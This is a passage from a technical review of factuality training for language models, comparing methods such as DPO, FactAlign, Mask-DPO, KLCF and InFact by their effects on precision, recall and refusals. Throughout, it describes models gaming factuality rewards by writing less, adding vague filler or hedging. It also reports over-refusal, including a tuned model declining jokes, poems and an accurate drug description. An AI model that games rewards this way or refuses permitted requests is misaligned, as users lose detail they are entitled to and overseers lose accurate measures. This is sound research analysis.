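where T(c) and T(r) are the numbers of claims in the chosen and rejected answers. If the two numbers are equal, the more precise answer must also contain more true claims. With 20 claims each and precisions of 0.8 and 0.6, the chosen answer has 16 true claims and the rejected one 12. Ranking by precision then agrees with ranking by detail level.

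This condition would have excluded the pair from the earlier example of length matching, where the chosen answer made 12 claims and the rejected one made 25. Of the six answers in that example, only the two with 36 claims each have equal claim counts, and their precisions are too close, so the question would yield no pair. A 20% tolerance in claim count would allow one, between an answer with 16 true claims out of 20 and an answer with 15 out of 25.

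The number of pairs lost by matching claim counts depends on how much the sampled answers vary. Suppose a question has ten answers averaging about 30 claims each, with a standard deviation of 25%, and each claim has a 55% chance of being true. About 10 of the 45 possible pairs then have claim counts within 10% of each other, and roughly 4 of those also differ in precision by more than 0.1. Most questions would still yield a pair, although the largest available difference in precision would be smaller. Requiring exactly equal counts would leave fewer than two pairs per question before the precision test, and about half of the questions would have none after it.

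Matching on length as well as claim count would discard more pairs. If claim count closely follows length, the second filter discards few additional pairs but also adds little. The loss is greatest when answers of similar length make very different numbers of claims, which is also when a length filter alone is least adequate.

Another option is to match the number of true claims. An answer with 16 true claims out of 18 could then rank above one with 16 out of 24. The chosen answer can be shorter, but only because it contains fewer false claims. This option may suit obscure subjects better, since a model that has already stated every fact it learned about a subject cannot replace its false claims with true ones.

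A developer could also build matched pairs by rewriting, much as Newman and colleagues built their SFT texts. This would keep more questions but discard claims, and the rewriting introduces errors. When Newman and colleagues ran test biographies through the external filter and rewrote them, MiniCheck classified only 94.4% of the claims in Mistral's texts as supported, compared with the 100% that a perfect process would give.

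Nobody has reported DPO results with claim-matched pairs, but a test of length balancing suggests that small differences in length matter. Chen, Thirukovalluru and colleagues trained Llama-3 on chosen answers averaging 466 in length and rejected answers averaging 449. They then replaced 40% of the rejected answers, which raised the rejected average to 468. The tuned model's biographies fell from 83.2 claims to 68.0, while precision rose from 57.3% to 59.7%. A 4% increase in the rejected answers' length came with an 18% drop in claims. The replacements may also have differed in quality, so length may not be the only cause.

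### Training only on what the model knows

The probe selects claims by whether the model appears to recognise them. In *Stick to What You Know*, Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026) varied the share of known claims in SFT data to test the effect of such knowledge. They took about 3,500 human-written answers to general prompts and asked the untuned Qwen3-4B-Base five questions about each factual claim, with two answers per question. A claim counted as known if at least two questions produced an answer implying it and at most two produced an answer contradicting it.

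They then trained the model on three versions of the data. Each had 1,777 answers and 302 refusals, but the factual claims in the answers were all known, half known or all unknown. They tested each trained model on biographies of 500 people and descriptions of 500 varied entities, about half of which have no Wikipedia page. The table gives the total number of true claims across all 500 prompts in each test.

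| Known claims in training | Claims per training answer | Biographies: precision | True claims | Refusals | Entities: precision | True claims | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 16.5 | 51.8% | 2,679 | 214 | 84.7% | 5,418 | 97 |
| 50% | 13.8 | 39.5% | 4,268 | 13 | 78.7% | 5,806 | 45 |
| 0% | 12.6 | 39.1% | 3,680 | 4 | 79.0% | 4,458 | 22 |

Moving from half known to all known raised precision and lowered the number of true claims, as expected from a trade-off between precision and recall. Moving from none known to half known, however, led the model to make more true claims at almost the same precision, perhaps partly because its training answers were fuller.

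Short training answers cannot explain the gain in precision, because the most precise model was trained on the answers with the most claims. It lost detail because it refused to write some biographies. It made about 9.4 true claims per biography it wrote, against 8.8 for the model trained on half-known claims, although it probably wrote about easier people. The number of refusals in the training data was constant, so the change was in when the model refused. If the training answers contain only known facts, lack of knowledge is a clearer signal to refuse. Kang and colleagues' experiment with randomly assigned "I don't know" labels also suggests this.

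The full method, Recall Rewrite, removes unknown claims from the human-written answers. It raised precision on biographies from 36.0% to 56.2%, but cut the number of true claims from 5,061 to 2,561 and increased refusals from 4 to 252. On the 248 people whom both models described, precision rose only from about 49% to 56%. More than half of the overall gain therefore came from not answering.

Most of those refusals were sensible. For 224 of the 252 people, fewer than 40% of the ordinary SFT model's claims were true. The ordinary model described the Danish archer Maja Jager as a Swedish singer, for example. But Recall Rewrite also refused some requests for jokes and poems, and it refused to describe the blood thinner Lovenox even though all 21 of the ordinary model's claims about the drug were true. Becker and colleagues also report a version of FActScore that counts each refusal as fully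 supported. Recall Rewrite scores 76.4% on biographies by this measure, 20 points above its precision on the answers it gave.

Lengthening the text before filtering can recover some of the lost detail. In another of the study's methods, the base model writes an answer, a verifier removes unsupported claims, and a second model rewrites the rest. Asking the base model to expand its draft before the verifier checks it raised the number of true claims in the tuned model's biographies from 2,453 to 3,663, and precision from 37.8% to 42.3%.

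The best result for detail came from UNIT-cut, an older method that Becker and colleagues retrained for comparison. It removes claims from human-written answers when the base model assigns them a low probability. Precision on biographies rose from 36.0% to 45.1%, while the number of true claims hardly changed, from 5,061 to 5,043. False claims fell by about a third, and the model refused only 3 of the 500 prompts.

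## Rewarding coverage as well as precision: FactAlign and KLCF

Matching two answers on length or claim count removes one reason for a model to say less, but it doesn't reward the model for saying more. FactAlign and KLCF both add that reward. FactAlign accepts an answer only if it contains many supported claims, and it also judges each sentence separately. KLCF compares an answer with a list of facts that the model could have stated.

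### Labels instead of pairs

FactAlign trains on single labelled answers. Huang and Chen (2024), in *FACTALIGN*, had a model answer questions about specific people, places, events and other objects, and scored each answer by F1@100. They labelled an answer chosen if it scored above 0.75 and rejected otherwise, which split their data roughly in half. (Amatya and colleagues describe the threshold as the model's own mean, but the published value is fixed.)

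The loss comes from Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, which is short for Kahneman–Tversky optimization. Let r be the log-ratio log[π(y)/π₀(y)] of an answer y, as in DPO. The loss for that answer is

λ₁ · [1 − σ(β(r − z))] if it is chosen,

λ₂ · [1 − σ(β(z − r))] if it is rejected.

The weights λ₁ and λ₂ compensate for unequal numbers of chosen and rejected answers. The reference point z estimates how far the whole model has moved from its starting point. To compute it, Ethayarajh and colleagues pair each prompt in a batch with the answer to a different prompt, average the log-ratios, and replace a negative average with zero.

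With both weights at 1 and β at 0.1, every answer starts with a loss of 0.5. If training makes a chosen answer ten times as likely, r rises to 2.3 and the loss falls to 0.44. But if training also makes the mismatched answers ten times as likely, z rises to 2.3 and the loss stays at 0.5.

KTO answers are not paired, so a trainer cannot match them on length and can at most balance length between the chosen and rejected groups. The reference point, z, does not remove a length difference between the groups, because training treats it as a constant. On general preference data, Ethayarajh and colleagues found that KTO without prior SFT kept answers at about their original length, while DPO made them much longer.

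### A label that short answers cannot earn

The threshold of 0.75 rules out short answers. When S is at most 100, F1@100 equals 2S/(T + 100), so a chosen answer needs S above 0.375 × (T + 100). Even if every claim is right, the answer needs more than 60 claims. At 80% precision it needs about 88, and at 60% precision or below no answer of any length qualifies.

Answers A and B from the first section, with 5 and 16 supported claims, would both be far below the threshold, as would an answer with 50 claims, all of them supported. The model can therefore learn that good answers are long, which is the opposite of the length confound in pairs ranked by precision.

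(The recall formula printed in *FACTALIGN* counts all claims, including unsupported ones. The published scores fit the usual definition better. The Gemma-2B starting model made 66.8 claims at 77.4% precision, which gives an F1 of 0.62 with supported claims only and 0.72 with all claims. The published score is 0.617.)

### Credit for each sentence

Huang and Chen add a second loss, fKTO, which treats each sentence as a short answer to the prompt plus all the preceding sentences. A sentence counts as chosen only if the verifier supports every claim in it. For an answer with n sentences, the total loss is

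L = L_KTO(answer) + λ · (1/n) · Σ L_KTO(sentence i),

with λ set to 2.

Suppose one answer has ten sentences, eight of them fully supported, and another has three sentences, all fully supported. Ranking the pair by precision would favour the short answer, and DPO would lower the probability of the whole long answer, including its eight supported sentences. With sentence labels, training raises the probability of those eight and lowers only that of the other two.

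Sentence labels also change the incentive to stop. The model reaches each later sentence only by continuing past the one before, so a higher probability of stopping makes all later sentences less likely. That raises the loss on each good sentence and lowers it on each bad one. Whether stopping early reduces the loss therefore depends on the accuracy of the next sentence, whereas in DPO it reduces the loss whenever the rejected answer is longer.

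However, a similar confound can reappear within sentences. If each claim has an 80% chance of being supported, a sentence with one claim passes 80% of the time and a sentence with four claims passes only 41% of the time. The sentence loss therefore favours simple or vague sentences. The F1 label on the whole answer works against this by requiring many claims.

### Twice the claims at nearly the same precision

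The table shows results on LongFact, where the test prompts ask for as many details and examples as possible. The counts of true and false claims are estimated from the average number of claims and the average precision.

| Model | Precision | All claims | True claims | False claims | F1@100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B, SFT | 77.4% | 66.8 | 51.7 | 15.1 | 61.7 |
| Gemma-2B, FactAlign | 79.6% | 135.1 | 107.5 | 27.6 | 86.5 |
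| Phi3-Mini | 74.4% | 81.5 | 60.6 | 20.9 | 66.9 |
| Phi3-Mini, FactAlign | 78.3% | 106.7 | 83.5 | 23.2 | 82.3 |
| Llama-3-8B | 71.9% | 121.5 | 87.3 | 34.2 | 80.0 |
| Llama-3-8B, FactAlign | 78.5% | 132.6 | 104.0 | 28.6 | 87.3 |

Gemma's F1 rose by 25 points almost entirely because the model wrote more, as Huang and Chen acknowledge. It also made more than 80% more false claims. The added true claims still outweigh these under Kang and colleagues' weights of +2 for a true fact and −3 for a false one, and Gemma's score rises from about 58 to 132. The clearest evidence of better accuracy comes from Llama-3, which made more true claims and fewer false ones.

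Part of the added volume comes from the general preferences from UltraFeedback that Huang and Chen mix with the factuality labels, because such data tend to favour long answers. The next table compares Gemma after one round of training with different data and losses. The claim counts in the last three rows are estimates from F1 and precision.

| Training | Precision | F1@100 | True claims | All claims |
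|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 77.4% | 61.7 | 52 | 67 |
| General preferences only | 69.9% | 68.9 | 68 | 97 |
| With factuality labels on answers | 73.3% | 73.1 | 73 | 100 |
| With labels on answers and sentences | 78.4% | 77.1 | 76 | 97 |

Training on general preferences alone brought the number of claims to nearly 100 but lowered precision by more than seven points. Adding the sentence-level loss then raised precision by five points and removed about six false claims per answer without reducing the number of true ones. This is good evidence that sentence-level credit can improve accuracy without making a model say less. When trained on the factuality labels without the general data, the model began to repeat itself and precision fell to 65.7%.

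In another experiment, Huang and Chen labelled some answers by precision and others by recall. The more answers they labelled by precision, the higher the tuned model's precision and the lower its recall. The labelling rule therefore directly affects how much the model says.

### Masking the wrong parts of a pair

Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Mask-DPO*, brought sentence labels into DPO. They sampled 32 answers per question, had an automatic annotator judge each sentence, and paired the answers with the highest and lowest shares of correct sentences. Their loss is

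L = −log σ(β · M_c − β · M_r),

where M_c adds up the log-ratios of only the correct sentences in the chosen answer, and M_r those of only the incorrect sentences in the rejected answer. Training ignores errors in the chosen answer and correct statements in the rejected one.

The mask can weaken a length confound. Suppose the chosen answer has five correct sentences and the rejected one has ten, of which four are false, including the last but not the first. In plain DPO, stopping earlier lowers the loss because the rejected answer contains five more decisions to continue than the chosen one. With the mask, only the rejected answer's four false sentences count, and they contain the same number of decisions to continue as the chosen answer, so stopping earlier no longer lowers the loss. It would do so again if the rejected answer had more false sentences.

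Gu and colleagues tested the mask with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 177 questions. The untuned model wrote 937 sentences, 461 of them correct. After plain DPO, it wrote 653 sentences, 447 of them correct. With the mask, it wrote 709 sentences, 548 of them correct, so the mask reversed about a fifth of the drop in sentence count.

However, the annotator's "correct" category includes sentences that state no facts, so a model can improve its score by writing more of them. By FActScore's count, the masked model made 5.9 true claims per answer and the unmasked one 5.7, a much smaller difference than in correct sentences. A printed example about the hei-tiki, a Māori neck pendant, fits this pattern. The untuned answer correctly states that the pendant is made of greenstone and that women traditionally wore it. The tuned answer omits both facts and ends with the hope that the explanation helps.

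Biographies, which were not part of the training data, lost more detail. The F1 scores in this table are calculated from the average counts.

| Model | Precision | True claims | False claims | F1@20 | F1@40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 30.3% | 16.8 | 31.6 | 0.49 | 0.38 |
| FactTune recipe | 38.0% | 15.9 | 24.0 | 0.53 | 0.40 |
| Mask-DPO | 39.4% | 12.2 | 15.2 | 0.51 | 0.36 |

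Mask-DPO had the highest precision but made 28% fewer true claims than the untuned model. Compared with FactTune, its precision was 1.4 points higher, but it made almost four fewer true claims. The mask changes which sentences the model learns from, but the loss does not reward coverage.

### A checklist of facts the model can state

*Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning*, which Baidu researchers released in September 2025 and revised in 2026, rewards coverage of particular facts. Its method, KLCF, first has the base model answer each training prompt eight times. One model extracts the claims, another checks them against Wikipedia, and a further step removes duplicates and unimportant facts from the supported claims. For the 14-billion-parameter model, that last step reduced about 38 supported claims per prompt to a checklist of 11.

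During online training with GRPO, a small verifier compares each new answer with the checklist. It marks every item as consistent with the answer, contradicted by it or missing from it. The three factuality rewards are:

checklist recall = consistent / (consistent + contradicted + missing)

checklist precision = consistent / (consistent + contradicted)

truthfulness = the average, over all claims in the answer, of a model's estimate that the claim is true

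Checklist precision is 0 if the answer addresses no item, and truthfulness is 0 if it makes no claims. A separate model estimates truthfulness without looking anything up. It was trained on claims from the base model that Wikipedia supported or refuted. KLCF also gives a small reward for general quality and penalizes answers longer than 850 tokens, with the penalty growing up to 2,048 tokens.

The next table applies the rewards to answers A and B, assuming a checklist of ten facts and plausible truthfulness scores.

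| | Answer A (5 of 5) | Answer B (16 of 20) |
|---|---|---|
| Consistent, contradicted, missing | 4, 0, 6 | 8, 1, 1 |
| Checklist recall | 0.40 | 0.80 |
| Checklist precision | 1.00 | 0.89 |
| Truthfulness | 0.95 | 0.80 |
| Total with equal weights | 0.783 | 0.830 |
| Total with weights of ¼, ¼ and ½ | 0.825 | 0.822 |

B scores higher with equal weights, but A scores slightly higher when truthfulness gets half the weight, as the Baidu researchers chose. A reward that includes coverage can therefore still favour the shorter answer.

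Unlike a count of claims, checklist recall does not increase when an answer adds filler, because true statements about something else match no item. Vague statements also add little, because the verifier is instructed to classify an item as missing if the answer omits part of its core information. For example, "born in Europe" would not match an item that names Warsaw.

Filler can still raise the truthfulness reward. If B adds 20 safe statements with scores of 0.98, its truthfulness rises from 0.80 to 0.89 and its total from 0.822 to 0.867, although it covers no more of the checklist. The length penalty limits how much a model can gain this way.

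### Comparisons on a 14-billion-parameter model

The table shows models tuned from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, a reasoning model. LongWiki recall uses K = 32 and LongFact recall K = 64. The win rates are for each tuned model against the starting model, as judged by GPT-4.1.

| Training | LongWiki recall | LongWiki precision | LongFact recall | LongFact precision | LongFact win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
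| Starting model | 0.503 | 0.532 | 0.403 | 0.760 | – |
| DPO, FActScore | 0.502 | 0.538 | 0.407 | 0.765 | 47.2% |
| DPO, KLCF's factuality rewards | 0.505 | 0.584 | 0.432 | 0.779 | 56.9% |
| GRPO, FActScore | 0.472 | 0.647 | 0.406 | 0.780 | 29.6% |
| GRPO, FActScore and number of claims | 0.616 | 0.568 | 0.652 | 0.757 | 70.3% |
| KLCF | 0.663 | 0.597 | 0.668 | 0.783 | 79.3% |

GRPO with FActScore as the only reward raised precision on LongWiki by 11.5 points and lowered recall by 3.1. Adding a reward for the number of claims raised recall above its original level but eliminated most of the gain in precision. KLCF achieved higher precision and recall than this combination.

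Most of KLCF's recall advantage over GRPO with FActScore comes from having any reward for quantity. Rewarding a simple claim count accounts for about three quarters of the difference on LongWiki and over 90% on LongFact. The checklist accounts for the rest and also adds two to three points of precision and nine points of win rate.

Recall and precision also don't measure everything that affects the judge's preferences. On LongFact, GRPO with FActScore matched the starting model's recall and slightly exceeded its precision, yet GPT-4.1 preferred the GRPO-trained model's answers less than 30% of the time. The true claims may have become less relevant or less specific, as in Chen and colleagues' experiments, but average recall and precision can't confirm this.

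A second set of experiments started from the base model, Qwen2.5-14B, and varied the weights.

| Rewards | LongWiki recall | LongWiki precision | LongFact recall | LongFact win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 0.661 | 0.435 | 0.614 | – |
| Checklist only | 0.678 | 0.424 | 0.729 | 95.0% |
| Checklist and truthfulness | 0.681 | 0.552 | 0.776 | 94.6% |
| Truthfulness only | 0.369 | 0.724 | 0.633 | 36.8% |

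When the reward scored only truthfulness, LongWiki recall fell from 0.661 to 0.369, a loss of about nine true claims per answer. The same model's recall rose slightly on LongFact, so the loss depends on the questions. The win rates of about 95% are less impressive than they look, because the opponent is a base model not trained as an assistant and KLCF's reward includes a score for human preference.

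One published comparison, using the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-14B, shows both a benefit and a drawback of KLCF. Before KLCF training, the model got the lawyer Amal Clooney's birth date, Oxford college and American law school wrong. After training, it got all three right in a much longer answer, but it also wrote that her work "continues to inspire" lawyers and advocates worldwide.

### Why the pairs barely changed recall

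Each DPO pair in these experiments consists of the best and worst of eight sampled answers, with no control for length. Ranking the answers by FActScore left LongWiki recall at 0.502 but raised precision by only 0.6 points. Because DPO had little effect of any kind, the recall result doesn't show that unmatched pairs are harmless. Ranking by KLCF's own factuality rewards raised precision by five points and still left recall at 0.505.

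A likely reason is that fixed pairs contain only the range of coverage in the starting model's answers. If all eight answers cover between four and six items of a checklist, no pair includes an answer that covers nine. In online training, the model can move from five items to six and then sample new answers around six. KLCF's settings allow roughly 400 such updates.

FactAlign supports this explanation. Its labels are also prepared before training, but Huang and Chen sampled and labelled new answers for each of three rounds. F1@100 rose from 77.1 after the first round to 86.5 after the third, whereas training repeatedly on the same answers made results worse. FactAlign also shows that methods without online training can increase the amount said if the labels favour long answers and each round uses new answers.

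However, generating new answers during training does not fix a bad reward, because online training reinforces whatever the reward favours, including brevity. Starting from the base model, GRPO with FActScore as the reward cut LongWiki recall from 0.661 to 0.532.

### What the model's own knowledge leaves out

A checklist drawn from the model's own answers adjusts to the facts the model can produce. If the base model can produce only three true facts about an obscure actor, an answer with those three facts gets full recall. F1@100 would give that answer a low score, which would encourage guessing.

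However, the checklist leaves out facts that the model knows but rarely states. A fact that appears in 5% of the model's answers has only a 34% chance of appearing in at least one of eight samples, compared with 83% for a fact that appears in 20% of answers. A language model then decides which claims matter, and this filtering step discards about 27 of every 38 true claims. An answer earns no recall for including a discarded fact, even an interesting one.

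The truthfulness model has a similar limit. It classified 83.5% of claims correctly on a test set with equal numbers of true and false ones, so it will sometimes penalize a true claim or reward a false one. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* acknowledges that relying on the base model's knowledge could reinforce its mistakes. Checking the training claims against Wikipedia reduces this risk but cannot add facts that the base model never produced.

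In *From Refuse to Richness*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) had two stronger models write the checklists instead. They trained Qwen3-4B with several rewards, then measured how much of the checklist its answers covered and what share of the answers had no unsupported sentences.

| Reward | Answers without errors | Checklist coverage | Claims per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21.4% | 0.459 | 16.0 |
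| No errors | 41.2% | 0.334 | 11.7 |
| No errors, number of supported sentences, and relevance | 30.8% | 0.418 | 19.9 |
| Checklist only | 9.7% | 0.546 | 36.0 |
| No errors, checklist, and relevance | 27.3% | 0.499 | 24.9 |

The third row shows that claim count is a poor substitute for coverage. The model made about four more claims per answer than before training but covered less of what the question called for. The fourth row shows the risk of using an outside checklist. The model covered more of the checklist, but fewer than one answer in ten was free of errors, perhaps because the checklist includes facts that a small model does not know. Combining the rewards modestly improved both measures over the untuned model.

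Others take the expected facts from documents or people. *Beyond Precision* (2026) extracts them from documents retrieved for the question, but uses them for evaluation rather than training. *Learning from Unreliable Operator References* (2026) trains customer support agents to cover the claims in human operators' replies, counting only claims that evidence supports. Combining this coverage with precision in an F1 score produced more substantive answers than precision alone, but also more hallucinations.

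## Vague and hedged answers: InFact and Factuality on Demand

KLCF's checklist gives little credit for vague claims, but most factuality scores have no checklist. In FActScore, Min and colleagues explicitly assume that every fact has equal weight, so "born in the twentieth century" counts as much as "born on 7 October 1955".

### Why vaguer claims raise the scores

Suppose a model is 70% sure of each of 20 details, such as a birth year, and certain of a coarser version of each, such as the decade. The detailed answer has 14 true claims on average, so its precision and F1@20 are both about 0.70. The coarse answer has 20 true claims and scores 1.0 on both. Leaving claims out lowers the detail level, S, but making them vaguer raises it, so a reward that only counts true claims can encourage vagueness even while it discourages omission.

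The size of the effect depends on how the verifier splits sentences. Song and colleagues treat "Jensen Huang founded NVIDIA in 1993 in California" as a single event and therefore one claim. VeriScore counts it as supported only if the evidence supports the founder, the year and the place. A finer splitter would split it into three claims. The table assumes that the model is 99% sure of the founder, 70% sure of the year and 80% sure of the place, and that errors are independent.

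| Sentence | Splitting | Expected true claims | All claims | Expected precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With year and place | One claim per detail | 2.49 | 3 | 83% |
| Founder only | One claim per detail | 0.99 | 1 | 99% |
| With year and place | One claim per event | 0.55 | 1 | 55% |
| Founder only | One claim per event | 0.99 | 1 | 99% |

Dropping the details raises precision under both rules. The number of true claims falls with fine splitting, so reporting S alongside precision would reveal the loss, but that number rises with one claim per event.

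VeriScore penalizes claims that are too vague to check, because it counts a claim as unsupported when the search results are inconclusive. When Song and colleagues had people check 320 claims against search results, the results were inconclusive for 42% of them, in some cases because the claim was too general. For example, "Martha had passed away" could refer to any Martha. A vague claim can still count as supported if a search can easily confirm it, as with "Yo-Yo Ma was born in the twentieth century".

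### What the verifiers do with a hedge

Min and colleagues' annotators marked each fact in FActScore as supported, not supported or irrelevant, with no label for uncertainty. When PerplexityAI's biography of Zamfir Arbore said that his life "is not well-documented", they marked this caveat as not supported. A caveat inside an answer can therefore lower a model's score, whereas FActScore's average leaves out complete refusals.

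Besides opinions and advice, VeriScore's instructions exclude hypotheticals, such as statements with "would be". In one example from the prompt, the extractor should keep a quotation from the basketball player Kevin Garnett but drop the speculation that NBA history "might have been different" if he had played elsewhere. The instructions have no rule for "may", "probably" or "around", so the treatment of "she was probably born in 1955" depends on the extraction model. According to Song and colleagues, FActScore and SAFE extract hypotheticals along with everything else.

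A hedge can also change an annotator's verdict on a claim. One claim in the study was that traits such as eye colour "can be chosen", while according to the search results, parents could in theory select embryos for such traits. Two annotators accepted the claim, and the third called the evidence inconclusive because "could" is weaker than "can".

These choices can matter more than the facts. Suppose an answer has ten claims that are 95% likely to be true and ten that are 60% likely, and the model hedges the second ten:

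| Treatment of the hedged claims | Expected true claims | All claims | Expected precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the hedge and check the plain claim | 15.5 | 20 | 78% |
| Skip the claim | 9.5 | 10 | 95% |
| Keep the hedge and accept the claim | 19.5 | 20 | 98% |
| Keep the hedge and reject the claim | 9.5 | 20 | 48% |

Depending on the verifier, a model trained on such scores may learn to hedge or to stop hedging, and neither change would be evidence that its factual knowledge had improved.

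### More argument than measurement

In the studies described so far, the evidence that factuality tuning makes answers vaguer is mainly printed examples and researchers' impressions. The ratings Newman and colleagues collected come closest to a measurement, but they cover only 100 biographies by one tuned model.

Newer evaluations can have the same gap. For example, *Only Say What You Know* (2026) measures the helpfulness of long-form answers by recall at K, which treats vague and exact claims alike.

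*Measuring vagueness and subjectivity in texts* (2023) describes VAGO, a program that measures vagueness by comparing the detail in a sentence, such as named entities, with its vague expressions. VAGO gave two sentences with the same subjectivity score detail ratios of 4/5 and 1/3. Running such a program on answers from before and after tuning would be a useful first test. It could miss a change from a year to a decade, since "the 1950s" contains no vague word like "tall". A better test would match claims about the same property, such as a birth date, and compare how exact they are.

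### When a coarser answer is better

A less detailed answer, such as a brief biography of an obscure person, is better than one with invented details. It is a loss only when the model could have accurately given more detail, such as a person's home town instead of just their country.

Cohen, Biswas and de Melo (2025), in *InFact*, built a reward around this distinction. Each training question has a ranked list of correct answers. For Barack Obama's birthplace, level 1 names the hospital in Honolulu, level 2 stops at the city, and level 3 gives only the United States. The reward for an answer is

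1/√j if it is correct at level j,

0 if the model declines to answer,

−1 if it is wrong.

Correctly naming the hospital therefore scores 1, the city 0.71 and the country 0.58. If a model has probability p of naming the right hospital, its expected score for naming one is 2p − 1. If its answer for the country is certain to be right, naming the hospital has a higher expected score than naming the country only when p is above about 0.79. Naming the hospital has a higher expected score than declining to answer when p is above 0.5.

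On the smallest model, Cohen and colleagues tried this reward with both PPO, an online reinforcement learning method, and DPO. They found no significant difference between the two and used only DPO for the larger models. For DPO, the reward ranks the two answers in each pair, but Cohen and colleagues do not describe how they sampled them.

The choice of training method affects how much caution the reward teaches, because DPO uses only the order of two answers, not the size of the gap between their rewards. When "the hospital" is paired with "the United States", the hospital is the chosen answer whenever it is correct. If the model gets such details right 60% of the time, the hospital is chosen in 60% of these pairs, even though the country has the higher expected reward. DPO therefore lowers the probability of being correct that the model needs before naming the hospital from 79% to 50%.

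Before this stage, supervised training teaches the model to replace a correct answer below the top level with one a level higher, and to replace a wrong answer with "I don't know."

### More correct answers, and more refusals

The training data combine 1,000 questions from each of three benchmarks. GRANOLA QA ranks answers from specific to general, as in the Obama example. QAMPARI and RoMEQA ask for lists, such as the cities where a company publishes newspapers. For these two benchmarks, the lowest level contains single correct items, the next contains pairs, and the top level contains the full list.

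The results on the test questions before and after training are below. Informativeness is GRANOLA QA's own score, which depends on the level of the answer.

| Model | GRANOLA accuracy | GRANOLA informativeness | QAMPARI recall | RoMEQA recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 45.1 → 56.7 | 37.5 → 51.9 | 3.1 → 10.8 | 1.5 → 10.4 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 51.3 → 62.6 | 42.9 → 56.8 | 4.3 → 11.5 | 2.3 → 11.8 |
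| Llama-3.1-8B | 61.1 → 74.8 | 53.4 → 64.2 | 8.9 → 17.4 | 4.9 → 13.1 |
| Mistral-7B | 59.9 → 72.5 | 53.9 → 64.1 | 8.6 → 13.6 | 5.5 → 12.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 55.5 → 68.8 | 51.7 → 60.7 | 5.2 → 11.5 | 4.9 → 10.9 |

Recall rose on both list benchmarks, while precision changed by −0.7 to +3.5 points. Ordinary fine-tuning on the most informative answers achieved part of the improvement, including 42–73% of the gain in informativeness.

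The GRANOLA results are harder to interpret, because a model can gain informativeness by answering more questions correctly at the same level of detail. Dividing informativeness by accuracy gives a rough measure of how specific the correct answers are. This ratio rose from about 0.83 to 0.91 for the two small models but fell slightly for the three larger ones, for example from 0.93 to 0.88 for Qwen. The measure assumes that wrong answers score zero on informativeness, which does not fit one published result, where the PPO model's informativeness (52.4) exceeds its accuracy (52.1).

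An ablation gives clearer evidence that the reward itself encourages detail. When Cohen and colleagues skipped the supervised stage for Llama-3.1-8B, accuracy rose by only 3.4 points over the untuned model, while informativeness rose by 7.7.

They also tested the models on other sets of short questions, where much of the gain in precision came from refusing to answer. On Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, Llama-3.1-8B's precision rose from 28.9% to 61.7% after tuning. But the tuned model answered only about 35% of the questions, and the share of all questions it answered correctly fell from 28.9% to 21.5%. Wrong answers fell from 71% of questions to 13%. With eight example answers in its prompt, the untuned model answered almost the same share of all questions correctly, 21.4%, with a precision of 55.7%.

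The reward may also have introduced a length confound in the opposite direction. Of 200 errors Cohen and colleagues examined, 13% were in answers much longer than the original model's. They suspect the model learned to treat length as a sign of informativeness. In the list data, the preferred answers are longer because a full list contains more items than a pair.

All these tests use short answers, usually a name or a list, so they do not show whether the training would make the claims in a long biography more specific. Extending the method would also require someone to rank the possible versions of each claim.

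### Asking for a set share of correct facts

The right balance between detail and accuracy depends on the user. Gong, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Factuality on Demand*, trained a model to accept a target, such as 90% correct facts, as part of the request. They used SFT instead of preference pairs and built the training answers by removing uncertain facts:

1. Mistral-7B writes a biography with no target.
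2. GPT-4 splits it into separate facts.
3. Mistral judges whether each fact is true, and the probability it gives to "True" becomes its confidence in that fact.
4. The procedure removes the least certain facts one at a time until the share that Wikipedia supports reaches the target.
5. GPT-4 joins the remaining facts into a paragraph, keeping the original wording where possible.

The procedure stops as soon as the answer meets the target, so it removes no more than the confidence ranking requires, but it can still remove true facts. Suppose a biography has ten facts. Ordered from least to most certain, they are one false, one true, two false and six true. To reach 80%, the procedure has to remove the first three, which leaves six true facts out of seven. An editor who knew which facts were false could have removed two of them and kept all seven true ones.

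If the fact Mistral is most certain of is false, no version can reach 100%, and the procedure produces no training answer for that target. The 450 people and ten targets could have yielded 4,500 training examples, but only 3,302 were usable.

Gong and colleagues tested the model on biographies of 183 other people. The table gives the percentage of answers that met each target.

| Method | 80% correct | 90% correct | 100% correct |
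|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned model, no target in the prompt | 15.9 | 5.5 | 0.0 |
| Untuned model, target in the prompt | 14.8 | 3.8 | 0.0 |
| Tuned model, target in the prompt | 18.7 | 12.6 | 23.6 |

At the strictest setting, which requested 100% factuality, 23.6% of the tuned model's answers (about 43 of 183) contained only verified facts. None of the untuned model's answers did.

The setting also doesn't control factual precision exactly. Asking for 100% produced more answers above 80% than asking for 80% did, because every fully correct answer also meets the 80% target. Short answers could explain this, since four claims that are each 70% likely to be true will all be true 24% of the time. Gong and colleagues say that answers at the 100% setting still contain some information, but don't give an average number of facts.

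Gong and colleagues also plot the number of facts in an answer against the share that are correct. The tuned model's curve lies outside that of the untuned model with the same instructions, so at around 90% correct, for example, its answers contain more facts. They acknowledge that the gap is small. They define informativeness in two ways, first as supported facts relative to length and later as the total number of facts, correct or not. At equal precision, an answer with more facts also has more true ones, so the second definition still supports their conclusion.

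Neither definition would account for replacing a year with a decade. The training data do not directly teach this change either, because the procedure removes whole facts rather than making them less exact. Gong and colleagues suggest more varied edits as future work, which could include replacing an uncertain year with its decade.

### A discount for generic answers

Yamamoto and Kawahara (2026), in *Style-Debiased DPO*, lowered the score of answers that a judge finds correct but that draw little on the source. They trained Llama-3-8B on synthetic text about 265 articles, mostly stories, and then tested whether it could answer questions without seeing the articles. In each preference pair, the chosen answer is a reference answer written from the source material and the rejected one is the model's own, so the pairs are not ranked by factual precision.

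The score for a rejected answer r, given the chosen answer c, is

f = J · min(1, v(r)/v(c)).

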